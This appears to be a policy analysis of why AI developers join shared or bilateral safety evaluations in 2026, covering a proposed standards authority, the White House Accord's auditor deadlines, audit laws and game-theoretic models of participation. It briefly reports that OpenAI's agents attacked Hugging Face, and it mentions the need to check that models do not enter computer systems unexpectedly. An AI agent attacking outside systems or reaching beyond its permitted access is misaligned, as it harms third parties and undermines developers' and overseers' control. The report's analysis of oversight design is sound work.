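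Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted an industry-led body under federal oversight, but they have not received government support. The White House told them to find consensus within the industry before the government became involved, according to Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays a report by The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September the three companies intended to go ahead on their own.

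The White House's demand for industry consensus is the clearest sign that politics favoured multi-party evaluation over bilateral testing in 2026. A developer can't produce that consensus by hiring an evaluator, so companies that wanted federal backing had to organise together.

They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stocktwits, it would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. The working group disagreed about whether the authority should test models itself. Some members favoured this because they thought CAISI lacked the resources to test leading models thoroughly.

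How they settle that disagreement affects whether membership would mean taking part in a multi-party exercise. It would if the authority tested all its members' models to one plan, as a permanent common evaluator. If the authority only approved auditors, each developer could choose one from the list and sign a private contract, so the testing would remain bilateral even though the standards were shared.

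The power to approve auditors would also give the largest developers some control over who may examine them and their smaller rivals. The working group considered Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, as a scientific adviser. She has the expertise, but METR might then assess developers under standards she had helped to write. Another possible adviser, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

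The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. As of early December, none appears to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a first standard. Axios' review of the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay lists the White House Accord but no new standards body. There is therefore little reason to believe claims that the authority is already running.

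### How it differs from FINRA

The comparison with FINRA makes the proposal sound stricter than it is at present.

| | FINRA | The proposed authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law for nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public | No legal duty to join |
| Funding | Mainly fees from member firms | Mostly from the industry, if the companies follow Hassabis's proposal |
| Enforcement | Can fine, suspend or expel firms and ban individuals from the industry | Powers not set out |
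| Government oversight | The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals | None planned at the start |

FINRA's penalties work because membership is compulsory. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer deal with the public, while a developer that left the AI authority could keep selling its models. The authority could publicise the departure, which might worry some customers, but a company expecting a very bad report might still prefer to leave.

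Industry funding is less of a problem for FINRA than it might be for the AI authority. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, so losing the goodwill of one would do it little harm. An authority with three founding members would depend heavily on each of them while also having to judge their models.

The authority could still be useful. Common standards for reporting incidents, for instance, would help even if companies followed them voluntarily. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the success of a FINRA-style regulator for AI would depend on its design. Without a legal duty to join or an agency to supervise it, though, the proposed body would be more like a trade association than FINRA.

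### What the White House Accord requires

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, which include internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

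The commitments became more specific on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report, lists the dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will check that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
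- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance with the Accord.

A company can meet the requirement for an external auditor by hiring one under a private, bilateral contract. The published milestones don't require the six companies to use the same auditor or tests, or to let anyone compare the results. OpenAI's four embedded assessments, which it has already linked to the Accord, are bilateral in practice.

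It is also unclear how much testing an auditor would have to do. An auditor that "monitors model safety" might run its own experiments on unreleased models, or it might mostly read the company's records. The company's own board committee will review whether the company has complied, and the committee is unlikely to object much if the company interprets the promise loosely.

### Audit laws and bills

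State laws, unlike the Accord, do not let companies withdraw, but they do not require shared exercises either. According to Tam, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A developer can do both without an outside evaluator. The Illinois law requires annual audits by an outsider. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

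Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, evaluations before release, or ways to shut down a dangerous system. None had become law by late November. Amodei's proposals overlap with them. He suggests that government agencies or licensed third parties carry out compulsory tests, and that the government be able to block a model's training or release under certain conditions.

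| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Outside assessment | Would a bilateral contract be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September | Each company hires an external auditor | Yes |
| California's law | In force | Not among the main duties that Tam describes | None needed for those duties |
| Illinois law | Audits start in 2028 | Annual independent compliance audit | Yes |
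| Bills in Congress | Not passed | Several would require audits or tests before release | Depends on the final text |
| Amodei's proposals | An outline for legislation | Tests by agencies or licensed third parties, and embedded evaluators | Probably, if developers may hire a licensed tester |
| Australia's plan | No draft law yet | Developers must allow independent evaluation | Probably |

A compliance audit can be narrower than an evaluation. An auditor may find that a developer fully followed its published framework but not learn whether the developer's latest model is dangerous. If the framework has weak thresholds, as some did according to the Future of Life Institute, a company could pass fairly easily.

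Lawmakers have good reasons to choose this design. A state can order a company to hire a qualified auditor and punish it if it doesn't. Ordering several rivals to agree on common tests would be much harder, and a legislature that tried would have to decide who ran the tests and what to do if one company delayed the rest. The simplest way to make shared testing compulsory is to have a government agency test every developer's models under one programme. Amodei's outline allows this, but it also allows separate private contracts.

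Such laws could even make shared exercises less attractive. A developer that must pay for an annual audit may feel it has had enough outside scrutiny, and its staff will have less time for anything voluntary. But if auditors worked to one recognised standard, developers could more easily join a joint exercise later because they would already have done much of the preparation.

### Whether the pressure came before participation

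In 2023, political pressure came first. The White House announced in May that leading developers would open their models to public testing at DEF CON, and the event took place in August. It is probably the best example of a government persuading developers to join a multi-party exercise. In July, several developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and within days Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised to advance "technical evaluations and benchmarks".

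The later exercises fit the explanation less well. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and METR's assessment of four companies ended in March 2026. Both exercises came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the resignations and essays of that September, so those events cannot have caused them.

Developers may still have joined with regulation in mind. California's law took effect the month before METR's assessment began, and deadlines under European law were approaching. The companies were rewriting their safety frameworks around this time, partly in response. Joining METR's exercise would have been a sensible way to prepare for outside scrutiny and gain some influence over what later became normal practice. However, no participant appears to have given this as its reason, and none of those laws required developers to join.

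Plans for the standards body also predate the September alarm. Talks began before Amodei's essay, and on 23 July the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator. They are unlikely to have come close to agreement within days of the attack on Hugging Face, so the idea is probably older than the attack. The alarm may have sped up the work, since OpenAI confirmed the plan within three days of the essay.

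Developers' actions after July are stronger evidence against the pressure explanation, because pressure was greatest then and they mostly responded with bilateral arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI brought in embedded assessors under separate agreements, METR assessed Anthropic alone, and six companies each promised to hire an auditor. Meanwhile, talks between Anthropic and OpenAI about a second round of cross-testing produced no announced deal, and METR's second shared exercise had not begun by December.

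Companies under pressure probably choose bilateral testing partly because it is faster. A company that wants to reassure people within weeks can sign a contract with one evaluator, while METR needed several months to arrange its shared exercise. The pressure also fell on particular companies. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had to convince people that its own systems were under control, and an industry-wide report would not have done that. The standards body is the main exception to this pattern, but its founders had started talking before the September alarm.

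## Where the explanations disagree and what the record can decide

Each explanation names something that a developer gains or loses by joining a shared exercise instead of relying on bilateral testing. They therefore fit into a single condition. A developer joins if:

extra learning + cost of being absent > exposed secrets + spoiled tests + legal risk

Every term counts only the difference from bilateral testing. Extra learning, for example, excludes anything the developer could learn from its own evaluator or from reading the published results afterwards. The term for exposed secrets also covers losing control over publication. Being absent harms a developer more as more of its rivals join, because people are more likely to notice its absence and those rivals may set the pattern for later rules.

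### A worked example

Suppose four identical developers are deciding whether to join. A developer that joins gains 1 from learning but loses 2.5 from the drawbacks of joining. A developer that stays out loses 1 for each other developer that joins. If n others join, a developer is therefore better off by 1 + n − 2.5 if it joins than if it stays out. All figures in this example are invented.

| Other developers that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
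|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining at a cost of 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gain from joining at a cost of 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

At a cost of 2.5, a developer gains from joining only if at least two others join. It would lose 1.5 by joining when nobody else has, or by leaving when everybody has joined. Full participation and no participation are therefore both stable, meaning that no developer could do better by changing its own decision alone. Nothing in between is stable: if two have joined, for instance, both would rather leave and the other two would rather join. The same four companies could end up all in or all out, so their absence does not prove that they dislike the exercise.

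If the cost falls to 1.5, no developer would join alone, but two can start together, and the other two then gain by following. Developers also need less confidence that others will join. If each of the other three is equally likely to join, a developer must believe that likelihood is above 50 per cent when joining costs 2.5, but only above 17 per cent when it costs 1.5. A common evaluator, better-protected tests or clearer law could each lower the cost this much, so we cannot tell which cost fell just because an exercise started.

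Whether two developers would want to start an exercise depends on whether staying out of one means missing a benefit or incurring a penalty. If they would miss a benefit, such as a say in future standards, two developers that each give up 1.5 to join end up 0.5 better off than if neither had joined. But if they would incur a penalty, such as bad press, two joiners escape it but still give up 1.5 for learning worth 1, so each is 0.5 worse off than if no exercise had taken place. Developers in that position would prefer that nobody started one, and an outsider would probably have to. The White House did so for the DEF CON event in 2023, and METR did so for its Frontier Risk Report.

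Real developers also differ from one another. Suppose joining costs the four developers 0.9, 1.9, 2.9 and 3.9. The first joins alone, which makes joining worthwhile for the second, and so on until all four have joined. If the first developer's cost rises to 1.1 and the others' stay the same, none of them joins. One cautious lawyer at one company might make that difference, so the number of participants is a poor measure of how willing developers generally are to join.

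### Published work on the same problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, analyse a similar game between two AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In their game, "cooperating" means continuing to invest enough in responsible development, which is broader than joining an evaluation. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so and if both gain a lot when they cooperate. It also helps if the company would lose little by cooperating alone, would gain little by exploiting the other's cooperation, and expects a bad result if neither cooperates.

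These factors apply fairly well to testing. A shared evaluator mostly reduces what a company loses if it cooperates and its rivals don't, because a rival that drops out does not leave with the company's secrets.

Askell and colleagues also note that a Stag Hunt is easier to solve than a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, each player wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, while in a Prisoner's Dilemma each does better by defecting whatever the other does. The worked example resembles a Stag Hunt if a developer that stays out misses the benefits of the exercise. It would become a Prisoner's Dilemma if the developer could stay out and still get most of the findings. Repeated exercises help in both cases, because rivals may be less willing to join a company that withdrew from an earlier one.

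Some recent models of the AI race also have two stable outcomes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) considers developers that always act safely or always act unsafely, where unsafe development risks losing all the gains. If that risk is below about 51 per cent, only "both unsafe" is stable, and if it is above about 92 per cent, only "both safe" is. In between, both are stable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rivals that can restrain themselves when AI capabilities run ahead of safety work. Under one of its assumptions about risk, the results depend on how fast safety work advances and how much the developers care about the future. The worked example leaves out both factors, and neither paper is specifically about evaluation.

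Research on computer security is closer to evaluation, because a company that shares security information also reveals its weaknesses. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, show how free riding can prevent sharing. Suppose, using invented figures in the simplest version of their model, that two firms would each spend 10 on security without sharing. If each shares half of what its spending produces, both can cut spending to about 6.7 and be just as secure. If one firm then stops sharing, the other has to spend 10 again. The firm that stopped still receives half the benefit of the other's spending, so it needs to spend only 5, but if both stop sharing, each has to spend 10.

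Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms choose freely, sharing nothing is the only stable outcome. Their model does not penalize firms for staying out, so nothing keeps all of them sharing. They suggest charging each firm for its partners' losses, minus the losses expected if everyone shared fully. AI developers would be unlikely to accept such a charge voluntarily.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more optimistic result by adding customers, who have more confidence in a firm when its competitor shares information with it. With this assumption, when one firm shares more, the other does too. Firms whose products are close substitutes also share more, because sharing reduces price competition. This suggests that AI developers who are close rivals could have good reasons to cooperate, but competition law is meant to prevent weaker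 price competition. If customers reacted badly to the cooperation, neither firm in the model would share anything.

The two models differ on whether sharing can last, but Laube and Böhme's survey, *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, concludes that organisations often share less than would be best for society. Low participation in AI exercises may therefore not need an explanation specific to AI.

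### Competition law or secrecy

Either competition law or secrecy could explain why developers have let METR test unreleased models but have kept them out of tests by rivals.

In September 2026, three days after Amodei called for an antitrust exemption, OpenAI's Lehane said his company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. This makes competition law a somewhat less likely explanation for OpenAI's caution, though not necessarily for Anthropic's. But Lehane was talking about discussions already under way. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* describes these as discussions about safety cooperation and does not mention access to unreleased models.

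Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Musk proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, but worried about liability. Liability is a third possible obstacle, and it makes the first two harder to separate.

Competition law and secrecy could each explain why developers avoid bilateral testing, and telling which matters would require a change in one but not the other. A favourable business review letter from the Justice Department would reduce the legal risk of testing each other's unreleased models but not the risk to secrets. If developers still refused to test each other's models after such a letter, that would be evidence against the competition law explanation.

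The opposite test would reduce the risk to secrets but leave the antitrust question open. A neutral host could run one developer's tests on a rival's unreleased model and give the results only to the rival. The developer that supplied the tests would never see the model's answers, but the two companies would still have an agreement with each other. If developers that had refused direct testing accepted this version, secrecy was probably the larger obstacle. The July antitrust bill would provide similar evidence if Congress passed it and developers didn't change their confidentiality terms at the same time.

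### Whether a common evaluator makes direct testing unnecessary

If a common evaluator gives developers everything they want from a shared exercise, they should lose interest in testing each other directly. Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in METR's exercise in early 2026, but they also discussed a second round of cross-developer testing that year. They presumably wanted something METR did not offer, most likely each other's private tests. This evidence is weak, because the talks may have begun before METR finished and they led to no announced deal.

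*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains why rivals might want an intermediary even if they trusted each other. There are so few leading developers that they can easily find one another and see when one breaks an agreement. The harder part is working out which of their data, computing power and technical discoveries complement each other, and then setting up and checking each deal. The paper also warns that cooperation could speed up AI development and increase the expected damage, so it proposes a fee. That worry applies more to pooling data and computing power than to testing.

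The number of contracts matters too. Two developers can test each other under one contract, while a common evaluator would need two, one with each developer. Four developers that all test one another need six contracts, while a common evaluator needs only four. Direct testing was therefore more convenient for the pair in 2025, and a common evaluator for the four in 2026, even if secrecy made no difference to either choice.

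An evaluator could find out how much direct contact between developers matters by running their private tests for them. Each developer would give the evaluator some of its best tests, and the evaluator would run them on every participant's models and tell each developer only about its own models' failures. If Anthropic and OpenAI joined and dropped their direct talks, this would be good evidence that an evaluator can replace direct testing. If they kept negotiating, they probably also valued conversations between their researchers, which are hard to hold through a third party.

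### Whether leaks keep companies out or only change the design

A developer that fears leaks may stay out of a shared exercise, or it may join and withhold its best questions. The exercises held so far mostly fit the second possibility. Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests in 2025, and METR relied mainly on tests it had developed. But the developers most worried about leaks may never have joined an exercise, and there is no comparable record of their decisions.

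Gal-Or and Ghose describe a company that did stop participating over a suspected leak. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services claimed that CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems, had passed information about vulnerabilities to third parties, including the company's potential competitors. The company cut its ties with CERT. A developer might react the same way if a shared evaluator let its private tests reach a rival. But the company had been willing to report to CERT until it thought a leak had happened, so the possibility of one had not kept it away.

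Gal-Or and Ghose assume that a little sharing brings firms more benefit than harm and that full sharing does the opposite, so firms in their model always share something but never everything. This result seems to support the view that leaks only change the design, but the model cannot show whether its assumption is true of AI tests.

An organiser could test whether fear of leaks keeps developers out by offering them two versions of the same exercise, one in which participants exchange question files and one in which a neutral host holds the files. If developers accepted only the hosted version, better design would be enough to overcome that fear. If they refused both, they might distrust the host as well, or have another reason for staying out. With so few developers, it would make more sense to ask each one in confidence about both versions than to assign the versions at random. The organiser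 could also check whether participants came back after a leak became public.

### Whether participation follows pressure

Pressure makes it harder for a developer to stay out of a shared exercise. If pressure is what determines participation, developers should join more shared exercises after serious incidents and fewer when public attention fades. The DEF CON event fits this prediction well. The 2025 exercise and METR's fit it less well because both took place before the alarm of summer 2026. After that alarm, developers mostly signed bilateral agreements.

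The planned standards body is the best recent evidence for the pressure explanation. When Altman spoke in support of industry-wide collaboration in September, he acknowledged the public's fear that competition might push safety aside, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

Meta's behavior is harder to explain. It took part in METR's exercise early in the year, when pressure was lower. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays a report that public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stalled a White House plan for a public-private regulator. The article adds that Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the standards body's first round of assessments. If pressure were the main influence, one would expect Meta to have been more willing in September than in February. But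 Zuckerberg may have objected only to these plans, not to outside testing in general. Meta's expected absence may also not be a refusal, because the founders had not settled which models would count as frontier models.

Experience in other industries suggests that the kind of pressure matters. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes for self-regulation. The nuclear industry's scheme inspects power plants and has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor it and impose penalties. People generally consider it more successful than the chemical industry's scheme, which has no such agreement. This comparison suggests that public criticism alone may not be enough to keep developers in a shared exercise that goes badly for them.

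Australia's planned law could test whether pressure explains developers' participation. The government wants a new regulator to enforce independent evaluation with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman. If developers covered by the law then accept more outside testing than other developers, pressure is a good explanation for testing in general. It would explain shared exercises only if the covered developers joined those too, instead of each hiring its own evaluator. But if the four participants in METR's exercise returned for another in a year with no new incident or legal deadline, pressure could not be the main reason.

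### The cases compared

The table below leaves out the government institutes' joint exercises because the institutes could get most of the models without the developers' agreement. "Fits" means the explanation would predict what happened, not that it was the cause. A dash means the case offers little evidence for or against the explanation.

| Case | Control | Learning | Common evaluator | Test leaks | Competition law | Politics |
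|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON event, 2023 | Partly | Partly | – | – | Against | Fits |
| Anthropic and OpenAI test each other, 2025 | Partly | Fits | Against | Partly | Partly | – |
| METR's exercise with four developers, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Fits | – | Partly | Partly |
| Talks on a second Anthropic–OpenAI round, 2026 | Fits | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Against |
| Embedded assessments, late 2026 | Fits | – | – | – | Partly | Partly |
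| Planned standards body | Against | – | Partly | – | Against | Fits |

The entries are matters of judgement, and some explanations are easier to fit to the record than others. The control explanation does well partly because it is flexible. If the four developers had refused METR's invitation, people would have said they wanted to keep control. They joined and kept the right to redact their own information, which also looks like a wish for control. The case is a poor test of the explanation because either outcome would have fitted it.

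The common-evaluator explanation is more vulnerable to contrary evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI worked together without a common evaluator in 2025, which counts against it, but they did so only by avoiding unreleased models. A direct exchange of unreleased models would be much stronger evidence. The competition-law explanation is marked "against" twice because rivals worked together despite the law, but that only rules out the view that the law stops all cooperation. The law may still have shaped what they agreed to do.

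### Weaknesses of the evidence

Only three of the six cases are completed exercises, and Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all three, so these are not independent observations. A habit of these two companies could easily look like a general rule about developers.

Compared with the 2025 exercise, METR's had a common evaluator and twice as many developers, included unreleased models, and let developers leave in secret. Any of these differences could have affected who joined.

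Most of the evidence about motives comes from the developers, usually in reports they had an interest in making flattering. A company is unlikely to say it joined because it feared a journalist's question. Documents written before the decision, such as emails between researchers and lawyers, would be more reliable. The FTC's investigation or California's lawsuit against OpenAI might make some of these public, although both are mainly about safety incidents.

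Refusals are the largest gap in the record, because an invitation that a developer doesn't take up is usually not made public. Four companies stayed to the end of METR's exercise, which would be 80 per cent of those invited if METR had invited five, but only a third if it had invited twelve. The exercise would look much less attractive to developers in the second case.

Evaluators could fill part of this gap by publishing how many companies they invited, how many declined and how many left, without naming them. Some developers would dislike even that, because the field is so small that outsiders could often guess which companies had refused.
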